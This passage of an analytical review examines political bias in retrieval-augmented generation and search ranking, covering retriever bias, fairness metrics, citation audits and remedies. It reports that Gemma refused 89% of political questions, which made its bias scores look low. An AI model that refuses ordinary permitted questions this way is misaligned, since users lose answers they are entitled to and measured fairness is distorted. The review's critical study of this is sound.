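Without documents, Llama 8B chose the liberal statement about 185 times out of 200. With the original retriever, whose bias is −0.43, it did so about 150 times, which gives the system a bias of −0.50. The system's bias reaches zero when the retriever's bias is +0.40. A change of 0.83 in the retriever's bias therefore shifts the system's bias by 0.50, so the sensitivity is 0.50 / 0.83, or about 0.60. With a neutral retriever, the system's bias would be −0.50 + 0.60 × 0.43, or about −0.24.

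If ε were zero, the system with a neutral retriever would have the model's own bias of −0.85. The gap means ε is about +0.61, more than twice the size of the retriever's contribution of −0.26. Because ε is also large and positive for all four strongly liberal models, "noise" is a misleading name. Kim and colleagues attribute ε to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. The instructions probably matter too. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers asked for "the best answer" when they provided no document, and for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when they provided one. A model that follows the second instruction should show much less of its own bias, whichever way the document leans.

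A model's bias without documents is therefore a poor predictor of the bias of a system built on it. Llama 405B and Mistral both have a bias of −0.81 without documents, but with a neutral retriever, Llama's would be close to zero and Mistral's would be about −0.29.

Kim and colleagues ran a parallel test on gender, asking models to name, for example, a famous athlete. The same calculation gives sensitivities of roughly 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 for politics. The researchers suggest that developers haven't trained the models to balance the names of public figures. A simpler explanation is that a document about an athlete contains a name the model can copy, whereas a document about gun control doesn't indicate which statement to choose.

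### Biasing the retriever the other way

To vary the retriever's bias, the researchers trained 120 versions of GTE-base, 60 for politics and 60 for gender. The political training rewarded a retriever for placing conservative documents closer to the question than liberal ones. For some versions, they retrained only the last few layers, and for others they blended the retrained model with the original. They then connected 20 versions for each subject to all six language models, which made 240 systems. For every combination of language model and subject, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the retriever's.

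They conclude that the best retriever is usually biased against the language model's lean rather than neutral. The evidence is fairly strong for Llama 8B and Mistral, where a neutral retriever would remove only about half of the system's bias. The evidence is weaker for the two larger Llama models, whose best values are +0.11 and +0.04. With 200 questions, a score near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so a neutral retriever may serve those models just as well. The −0.22 for Gemma 27B means little, because its answers hardly respond to the retriever, so a tiny error in the line would greatly shift the point where it crosses zero.

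The paper also points out that a retriever with 109 million parameters can overcome the bias of a language model with 405 billion. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Llama 405B's answers followed the documents most closely. With Qwen 2 7B, which has a strong lean and low sensitivity, no retriever brought the system's bias to zero.

Retraining made the retriever somewhat worse at ordinary search. On standard search tests, the score for the top result fell from 0.526 to between 0.481 and 0.513 for five of the six political optima and didn't change for the sixth. Strengthening the part of each query's embedding that points towards the word "republican", a kind of one-word polar axis, also shifted the answers, but the search score fell as low as 0.369. Picking a document at random from the top three or top eight had no effect, because most of those documents were liberal as well.

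A retriever tuned to balance one language model can produce strongly biased answers with another. The version that balances Mistral has a bias of +0.53. Connected to Llama 405B, it would produce a system bias of about 1.00 × 0.53 − 0.04 = +0.49, as far to the conservative side as the original system was to the liberal side. A company that replaced its language model without retesting the retriever could therefore reverse the political lean of its answers. Small changes in the collection matter less. A retriever tuned for an even split of liberal and conservative documents still gave nearly balanced answers when the researchers varied the mix slightly.

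### Several documents at once

Real systems usually read more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to two, three and five documents by giving each position its own weight:

system bias = w1 × bias at rank 1 + w2 × bias at rank 2 + … + b

The constant b combines the model's bias and ε. In an invented example, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2 and b is −0.2. A conservative document followed by a liberal one gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, while the reverse order gives −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. So order can matter even when the model reads every document.

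To estimate the weights, the researchers varied the probability of a conservative document at each rank, testing 36 combinations of probabilities for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five. On political questions, the fitted equation predicted the bias of combinations not used to fit it with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on the first and last, and Qwen on all of them about equally.

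Their program, FARO, then chooses documents by relevance minus a penalty. The penalty depends on the document's side and the weight of its position, so it is largest for a liberal document in the position the model attends to most. The program tries 81 penalty strengths and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and +0.1. The table shows the measured bias before and after using FARO. In the last column, 1 is the most relevant selection possible from 20 candidates and 0 is the least relevant.

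| Model | Two documents | Three documents | Five documents | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.26 → −0.04 | −0.24 → −0.06 | −0.25 → +0.04 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.18 → −0.14 | −0.14 → −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.35 → +0.05 | −0.36 → +0.04 | −0.37 → +0.08 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.38 → +0.14 | −0.47 → +0.05 | −0.42 → −0.04 | 0.81 to 0.88 |

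The measured bias met the target in eight of the twelve cases. For Gemma, the program kept the most relevant documents, evidently because the equation predicted an acceptable bias, but the actual answers were more biased than that. Reading more documents didn't remove the bias by itself. The collection was evenly balanced, yet Qwen's bias without FARO was −0.32 with one document and −0.42 with five.

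Gemma's low scores are also misleading, because a refusal counts as zero. Without documents, its bias was only −0.10, but it refused to answer 89% of the 200 questions. The published rates imply that it answered 22 questions and chose the liberal statement in 21 of them. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues warn against treating refusals as fairness.

The documents in this study were short political statements, and the answer options appear to come from the same set. If so, the retriever could give the model one of the two options almost word for word, which would make the answers look more sensitive to retrieval than they would be with ordinary web pages. GTE-base had a bias of −0.12 on this balanced collection, compared with −0.43 in the earlier study, which suggests that much of the earlier bias came from the documents.

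### Which facts survive when the model reads all sides?

A model given articles from every side must still select what to leave out of its answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this selection in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, using 1,907 questions about American news. For each question, they supplied three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

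GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from each article alone, and a program split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. Roughly 47,000 of these appeared in more than one side's answer. The rest appeared on one side only. Of these, 19,200 were neutral and 5,200 were slanted, meaning that including them could sway a reader. A slanted fact can be true. For example, an article about a minimum-wage bill might mention that its sponsor once owned a failed restaurant.

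People often disagree about what is slanted. The automatic labels agreed with the combined judgement of five annotators (kappa 0.45) more than a single annotator agreed with the others (about 0.35).

The researchers then gave language models all three articles and checked which facts appeared in the answer. The table shows the share of each side's slanted facts that eight models reproduced on a sample of 500 questions.

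| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 65% | 64% |

The paper offers weak evidence for its conclusion that models selectively amplify some sides. On the full set of questions, four older models reproduced 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more of the right's slanted facts than of the centre's, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. Several newer models reproduced the centre's facts most often.

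The difference between left and right is more consistent. Seven of the eight models reproduced more of the right's slanted facts than of the left's, and the average gap for all eight is about 6 points. Each percentage is uncertain by 5 or 6 points, and the seven results aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions. If the gap is real, it is in the opposite direction from the liberal lean that models show when they have to pick a statement. Models could show both patterns, since an answer can report a right-wing claim without endorsing it.

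Larger models were no more neutral. Within both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the model with about ten times as many parameters reproduced more slanted facts from every side. Lai and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the slant, including further training and a simple instruction to be neutral. All four lowered the share of slanted facts in the answers but also reduced how many of the other facts the answers covered. The strongest method cut the slanted share of Llama 2's answers from 7.9% to 2.6% and their coverage of other facts from 45% to 23%.

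Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. After the same training, Llama 2 reproduced a larger share of the slanted facts from all three sides. Those facts could make up a smaller part of the answers only if the answers contained over three times as many facts in total, but the paper says they contained far fewer. Perhaps the researchers left empty answers out of one measure but not the other.

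### How close are these tests to real answers?

Making a model choose between two statements reveals a preference that users might never see, because a real answer can present both. In 2026, *The Washington Post* asked current chatbots political questions that let them present both sides. According to Jewish World Review's reprint of the article, *AI politically biased*, Gemini gave both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers, while the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. A forced choice would hide this difference if both models picked the liberal statement.

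Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether documents were liberal or conservative. In a check with three categories, it agreed with people 60% of the time, compared with 64% agreement between people. The system's measured bias doesn't depend on this judge, because the answer statements came with known labels. But random errors in judging the documents would pull the retriever's measured bias towards zero. The same change in the answers would then seem to follow from a smaller change in the documents, so the sensitivity would look too high.

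Most of the language models in the three studies are also old, dating from 2023 or 2024, and none is a leading model of 2026. Newer models' answers will probably still respond to the documents, but the particular sensitivities and best retriever values may differ. Current products also write their own search queries, often several per question, so the retriever no longer receives the user's wording directly.

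### What do AI search products cite?

Audits of deployed products examine the sources those products cite, which reflect the combined effect of the model's queries, the search engine and the model's selection. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the political leaning of the news sites that three companies' models cited. The last column is the right share minus the left share.

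| Company | Left | Centre | Right | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | −0.14 |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | −0.26 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | −0.22 |

The paper's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to about 100% only as shown here.

Ordinary search may also lean left, so a left lean in AI citations doesn't show that AI makes search more left-leaning. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) compares the two using estimated visits to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. On a scale from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), visits from ordinary search averaged −0.43, almost the same as visits from Perplexity (−0.41) and Gemini (−0.42). Visits from Claude were further left, at −0.72. These figures cover every subject, not just politics, and count the links people followed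 rather than the links they saw.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared the references in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with the ordinary results for the same queries. Zhou and colleagues report that the summaries drew more on right-leaning and centrist sources than the ordinary results did. But only about a fifth of the sites had a political rating, so the comparison doesn't cover the rest.

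An Icelandic audit, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), found that 57% of 153 references to news outlets with known audiences were to outlets whose audiences lean right. If the references were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

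Publishers influence these results by deciding whether AI companies can access their sites. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had blocked at least one AI platform by the end of 2025, and reliable outlets from the centre to the left were the most likely to do so. This shifted the pool of sites still available to ChatGPT and Perplexity to the right. In Britain, *Revealed*, by the think tank IPPR, found no BBC citations from ChatGPT or Gemini, partly because the rules about access were unclear. An auditor who sees only the citations could mistake the effect of publishers' decisions for bias in the retriever.

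The products also differ greatly in the sources they use. Before the 2026 midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days (*Inside AI's election news diet*, 2026). Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, so some of the difference came from the choice of queries, before any search engine had ranked a page.

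Naming a source doesn't always reveal its politics. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

Answers can also shift towards the user's side without a substantial change in the cited sources. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary study from Princeton University, had 160 Americans ask the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The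 cited sources didn't differ substantially, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, and an audit of citations alone would have missed it.

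## Should results on debatable questions be balanced, and how?

Whether a one-sided list of results is unfair depends on what the reader should have seen instead, and researchers disagree about that. Some want each side to get equal exposure, some want the results to reflect the mix of opinions in the collection, some want neutral documents to come first, and some want to give people what they asked for.

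### The case for each goal

DUO treats equal exposure as the ideal. Ziems and colleagues argue that responsible search should return a range of documents that is balanced as well as relevant, partly because people trust whatever comes first. But they warn that balance could amplify hate or spread misinformation in some debates, so they urge anyone who uses DUO to choose topics carefully.

Exactly equal exposure is hard to reach in a single list. Under the usual logarithmic discount, the order C S C S C S gives the essays for capitalism 57% of the exposure. The most even order of the six essays is C S S S C C, which gives them 53%. A search engine could do better by choosing at random which side goes first, which would give each side half the exposure over many searches.

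Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that each opinion should get exposure in proportion to how common it is. The question "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" has one answer, and more evidence should bring a system closer to it. A query about what small business owners think of current tax policy has no single answer because the owners disagree, and good results preserve that disagreement. They respond to the objection that this would amplify fringe views by saying that a rare opinion should get a small share of exposure rather than an equal one.

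Their approach treats the collection as a sample of what people think. They concede that this fails if the collection is biased, which seems likely on the web, where people with strong feelings post more and campaigns publish hundreds of pages. Proportional exposure also does little for small minorities. An opinion found in 5% of documents would average half a result per ten-result page, so at least half of all results pages would leave it out.

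A search engine can favour neutral documents instead of dividing the results page between sides. Zerveas (2024), in *Improving Information Retrieval through Contextual Ranking with Large Language Models*, argues that a purely factual document should rank above an equally relevant but openly biased one. Someone who asks whether inflation is higher now than in the 1970s doesn't need an article full of words such as "wokeness" or "neoliberal". Zerveas doesn't apply this to every search. Job applicants have a gender, for instance, so equal exposure across genders suits a list of applicants better than neutrality does. Ziems and colleagues add that biographies of election candidates can be strictly factual and still help whichever candidate is listed first.

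Zhao and colleagues instead judge results by whether they match the user's request. In their example, a user wants an essay against stricter animal protection laws in Africa but gets articles in favour of them. This standard is hard to dispute when the user names a side, but it doesn't settle what to return for a query that names none.

### An open question and a settled one

The table applies these goals to a page of ten results for each of two questions. In this hypothetical example, 60% of the documents about the minimum wage support raising it, and 80% of those about global warming say people are the main cause.

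| Goal | Should the minimum wage go up? | Are people the main cause of recent global warming? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 5 for, 5 against | 5 yes, 5 no |
| Proportion to the collection | 6 for, 4 against | 8 yes, 2 no |
| Proportion to expert opinion | Depends on the experts and on the size of the increase | Almost all yes |
| Neutral documents first | Summaries of research on wages and jobs | Encyclopedia entries and science reports, which say yes |
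| What the user asked for | Only arguments against, if the user asks for those | Only arguments for "no", if the user asks for those |

Equal exposure is reasonable for the minimum wage, but for global warming it produces false balance, presenting a poorly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one. A reader of the five-to-five page would reasonably but wrongly conclude that scientists are split. Matching the collection reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the number of pages that make a claim is weak evidence of whether it is true. Agrawal and colleagues reserve their approach for questions about opinion, so they wouldn't use it here, though it would suit "What do people think causes global warming?"

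Expert opinion is a good guide to the settled question but to only part of the open one. Economists can estimate how many jobs a given minimum-wage increase would eliminate and how many families it would lift out of poverty, but they have no special authority on whether the reduction in poverty is worth the lost jobs. Most debatable questions mix facts and values like this, so a results page could fairly give both sides of the value judgement while holding both to the same evidence.

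Neutral documents can work well even on settled questions, because a document can be neutral in tone and still give a definite answer, as an encyclopedia entry on global warming does. On a contested question like the minimum wage, a careful summary may serve a hurried reader better than one polemic from each side. But such summaries don't exist for every question.

People sometimes have good reason to search for the wrong side of a settled question. A fact-checker or a teacher, for example, may need the best-known arguments that global warming is natural. A search engine can return those arguments without presenting them as accepted science.

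No single goal works for both questions. A sensible policy would follow an explicit request for one side, follow the evidence where there is a settled answer, and otherwise show each main position in the first few results. The last requirement is weaker than equal exposure and easier to defend, because it can be justified even if the positions don't deserve equal attention.

### Why a DUO of 0 doesn't mean a fair list

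DUO can reward false balance even more strongly than an even split does. Suppose nine of ten pages accept that people are the main cause of global warming and one denies it, with scores of +1 and −1. DUO reaches 0, its best score, only if the page that denies it comes first or second. That page then gets 22% or 14% of the exposure under the logarithmic discount, although it makes up 10% of the list. Moving it to fifth place raises DUO to 0.67, and putting it last gives 1, the worst score.

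A low score can also be misleading if the wrong sides were chosen. If the two poles were raising the minimum wage to $15 and raising it to $20, a list that alternated between them would score close to 0 but might include no documents opposing an increase. As with a list made up only of essays for capitalism, the score can't show that a position is missing from the documents.

### Who decides that a question is open?

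Every method needs a rule for which questions deserve balance. The questions behind DUO come from topics that Wikipedia editors fight over. This rule selects topics by how heatedly people argue about them, not by how uncertain the answers are, and climate change is one of those topics.

Agrawal and colleagues selected subjects by how mixed the opinions in the collection were, keeping only those with a sentiment entropy of at least 0.6. If opinions were either positive or negative and the entropy is in bits, a subject would qualify once about 15% of its opinions were on the minority side. This rule is harmless for hotel reviews, but for public controversies it would let anyone who could publish enough pages get a settled question treated as open.

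People also decide what counts as left and right. The news collection that Tang and colleagues used takes its political labels from AllSides, an American company with a panel of news specialists from across the political spectrum. The balanced news test by Zhao and colleagues and the outlet ratings behind PRISM also come from AllSides. If its panel places the centre too far to one side, all three studies will share the error, so agreement among them won't reveal it.

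A panel is still better than having no one accountable, because its members can explain a rating and change it. When GPT-3.5 names the two sides of a question, nobody has to defend the choice. Publishing those two sides next to every bias score would at least let readers object to them.

### What each remedy requires

Few of the remedies need people to label documents by viewpoint, but all of them need some outside information.

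| Remedy | What someone has to supply | Viewpoint labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal marginal relevance | A setting for how much variety to add | No |
| One query per perspective | A language model that lists the perspectives | No |
| Projecting the query | The perspective the user wants | No |
| Political embeddings (PRISM) | Political ratings of news outlets | One per outlet |
| Training for neutrality | A list of loaded words, and documents known to be relevant | No |
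| Reordering by DUO | Generated articles for each side | No, the request fixes the side |

All of these change what the retriever returns. When a language model writes the answer, developers can also train the retriever to be biased in the opposite direction from the model.

### Adding variety, or searching once per side

Maximal marginal relevance is a general way of avoiding repetition in search results. It builds the list one document at a time and each time picks the one with the highest value of

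λ × similarity to the query − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any document already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with variety. In the toy example from the start, the pro-capitalism essays have a similarity of 0.91 to the query and the pro-socialism essays 0.87. Essays on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and essays on the same side about 1. With λ at 0.75, the first pick is an essay for capitalism. A second one would then score 0.44 and an essay for socialism 0.50, so socialism takes second place. The full order is C S C C S S, and DUO falls from 1 to 0.07.

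The method works here only because opposing essays have dissimilar embeddings. Agrawal and colleagues point out that opponents often share a vocabulary, in which case the method treats the other side as a repeat. Suppose an essay for socialism uses nearly the same words as the first pick and has a similarity of 0.9 to it, while another essay for capitalism is worded differently and has a similarity of 0.7. Second place then also goes to capitalism, by 0.51 to 0.43.

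The alternative is to search for each side separately. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list perspectives on each question without seeing the benchmark's own list, used each perspective as a query, and took documents from each query's results in turn. This method makes use of retrievers' tendency to favour documents that agree with the query, which is otherwise a fault.

They tested both remedies on the BERDS questions. Coverage is again the share of questions whose top five results include every perspective, and "useful" is the share of passages that support at least one perspective. "Variety" means maximal marginal relevance.

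| Collection and retriever | Coverage before | With variety | Query per side | Useful before | With variety | Query per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 18.8% | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 30.9% | 27.9% | 33.2% |
| Web snapshot, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 46.1% | 45.4% | 44.2% |
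| Web snapshot, DPR | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Web snapshot, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| Google's pages, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 25.0% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 44.9% |
| Google's pages, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 52.6% |

Adding variety raised coverage in four of the eight settings and made the passages less useful in all eight. Running a separate query for each perspective raised coverage in six settings and usefulness in five. On average, coverage rose by only 0.4 points with added variety and 1.0 with separate queries. With about 2,400 test questions, changes of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

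Neither remedy comes close to solving the problem, since even the best result in the table misses at least one perspective on two-thirds of the questions. Switching from Contriever to the stronger NV-Embed-v2, without either remedy, raised coverage on the web snapshot to 40%, about three times the gain from either remedy. Chen and Choi didn't try the remedies on NV-Embed-v2, so we don't know whether the gains would combine.

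Searching once per side also requires a call to a language model and several searches for every question, and it can't find a perspective that the language model doesn't list. The perspective listed first always supplies the first result, so if GPT-4 tends to list the supporting side first, the method would favour that side. Shuffling the perspectives would prevent this. *DIVERGE* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, in which a language model turns an answer into a question and the system searches with that question to represent a viewpoint.

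### Following a stated perspective

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is for users who have named a side. They compute one embedding for the whole query, q, and another for the part that states the perspective, p, and then change the query to

q − (q · p / |p|²) p

The paper describes this as emphasising the perspective, but the formula removes the part of the query that points in the direction of p. In the toy example, suppose a user asks for the case for capitalism and p is (3, 1), the embedding of the essays for capitalism. Applying the formula to the query at (1.1, 1) leaves (−0.19, 0.57), whose similarity is 0 to the essays for capitalism and 0.80 to those for socialism, so the user would get the wrong side. In the real tests, p represents a short phrase, such as a request for opposing claims, not a whole position, which may be why the method doesn't fail this way.

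Across six tasks, projecting both queries and documents slightly raised the share of searches with the right document in the top five, from 44.3% to 46.4%. Simply adding the perspective's embedding to that of the rest of the query gave 45.8%.

Zhao and colleagues report a larger benefit when GPT-3.5 used the results to write essays for or against a claim. They measured the correlation between the side requested and how positive the essay's language was. It was −0.02 with the ordinary retriever, 0.16 with no retrieval, 0.21 with projection and 0.39 with documents known to be right. Most of the gain from projection therefore came from undoing the ordinary retriever's harm.

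The test is weak. Positive language is a poor guide to an essay's position, since someone can oppose military recruitment in schools by writing warmly about childhood. The paper also describes only 30 examples. With 30 essays, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, yet the paper marks even the correlation of 0.16 as significant.

### Choosing articles by their politics

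PRISM places articles on political axes with named ends, so it can capture opposition between articles, which ordinary embeddings don't. Sun and colleagues used one embedding model to measure each article's relevance to the query and PRISM to measure the political distance between articles. They then used a search algorithm to choose a set of articles that did well on both. They report that, on two collections of American news, PRISM gave more political diversity than other embeddings at the same relevance. The paper shows this only in graphs, so it isn't clear exactly how much relevance is lost.

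The result is partly circular. Sun and colleagues trained PRISM on the ratings of news outlets and then measured diversity with ratings of the same kind:

diversity = average difference between the ratings of every pair of articles

The ratings in one of the collections run from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Six articles split evenly between the two extremes score 2.4 on this measure. Replacing one article on each side with a centrist one lowers the score to 2.1, so the measure, like DUO, gives higher scores to strong opinions than to moderate ones. The order of the articles doesn't affect the score, so a set with all the left-wing articles first scores the same as one that alternates left and right.

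Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM takes more computation than an ordinary embedding model and that extending it to other countries would require local news and local ratings.

### Rewarding neutral or representative results

Zerveas builds the preference for neutral documents into training. The method, first published in *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022), scores 1,000 candidate documents for a query together. It penalises the retriever for ranking relevant documents too low and, with an adjustable weight, for putting documents with loaded words in the top ten.

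Zerveas tested this only for gender, using lists of 158 words for each sex. On 215 queries, relevance fell roughly in a straight line as neutrality rose. On an easier test set, making the neutrality penalty eight times as strong raised neutrality from 0.967 to 0.985 and lowered relevance from 1 to 0.944, where 1 means the top result was always relevant.

The thesis suggests extending the method to politics but doesn't test this. A word list seems less suited to opinions than to gender. An essay can argue forcefully for socialism without using any loaded words, and a careful history of the term "neoliberal" has to use it constantly.

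Agrawal and colleagues tried to make search results represent the opinions in a collection. A language model split each document into one piece per subject and added a description of the opinion in each piece. In tests on reviews of three hotels and a forum for online sellers, this brought the mix of positive and negative opinion in the results 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. Five colleagues preferred the resulting answers in 38 of 48 comparisons.

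The improvement may come from splitting the documents rather than from adding opinion descriptions. With the language model used for the main forum results, splitting alone gave a wider spread of opinion (13.1) than splitting and adding descriptions (11.6), compared with 9.1 for the original documents. The complete method also reduced the range of sellers represented, with results including an average of 68% of the business size categories, down from 78%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for political questions, where opinions are harder to classify than complaints about a hotel room.

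### Reordering by DUO

Ziems and colleagues suggest using DUO to reorder results but leave testing this to future work, so nobody knows how much it would reduce relevance. They point to earlier research suggesting that training a retriever on a fairness score can be unstable.

The slow calculation of the best and worst orders matters less if the aim is only to reorder one list. The best and worst sums are the same however the documents are ordered, so a program can skip the rescaling and look for the order with the highest discounted variance. It could start with the two documents furthest apart and keep adding whichever one increases the variance most. This would be fast but wouldn't always find the best order.

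A bigger problem is that this procedure, applied to a retriever's top 100, could move a barely relevant polemic from the bottom to the top. Even among ten relevant pages, it would put the most strongly opinionated ones first and the neutral ones last. A developer would need to limit how far a document could move, or reward neutral pages separately.

### The same tools can order results for persuasion

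A program that can find the most balanced order of results can also find the most one-sided order. Ziems and colleagues used both kinds of order in their experiment on readers. A company or government that wanted to influence opinion would only have to reverse the program's goal and choose a side, and the experiments on readers suggest that strongly one-sided results can shift mild opinions.

Most of the other remedies are just as easy to misuse. Someone could run the query for one perspective and drop the other, or use PRISM to pick the articles closest to a party's position. Maximal marginal relevance is the hardest to misuse because it contains no information about which side is which. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method could surface fringe or harmful views. They argue that weighting opinions by how common they are reduces this risk, but don't claim that it eliminates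 it.

An outside audit with DUO would detect a search engine that ranked one side first, but not one that left the other side out, which is probably the more effective way to favor a side.

### What does the law require?

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to requiring such audits, though it doesn't mention viewpoint balance. Its strictest rules apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess each year whether their services pose "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. The assessment must consider how their algorithms are designed. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of whether the companies meet their obligations.

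A company could therefore treat one-sided rankings as a risk to elections and measure them. But neither article requires a balance of viewpoints or prescribes a way to measure it, so a company can comply without reporting anything like DUO or a lean. Article 40 may be more useful to researchers, because those who are approved can use it to request internal data for studying systemic risks. The data could include the pool of documents from which a search engine chose its results, which outsiders need to measure ranking bias.

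Germany's State Media Treaty of 2020 explicitly aims to protect diversity of opinion by forbidding influential search engines and other intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content. But this rule protects publishers rather than viewpoints. A search engine could apply the same criteria to every newspaper and still rank all the articles for one side first.

American courts have been more sceptical of such duties. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), activists sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving pro-democracy material about China out of its results in the United States. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case, ruling that the First Amendment protects a search engine's editorial choices. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a US law requiring balanced results would face a constitutional challenge.

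Any regulator that did require balance would have to choose one of the competing goals. One possible starting point is *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), which identifies the parties that search results and language models mention before elections and, for the European elections, sorts them into five groups from radical left to radical right. Equal exposure for the five groups would give the two radical ones 40% of the mentions, however few votes they received. Exposure in proportion to past votes would favour established parties over new ones. Counting mentions also doesn't show whether a page praises or attacks a party, so a regulator would still need a way to measure viewpoint.
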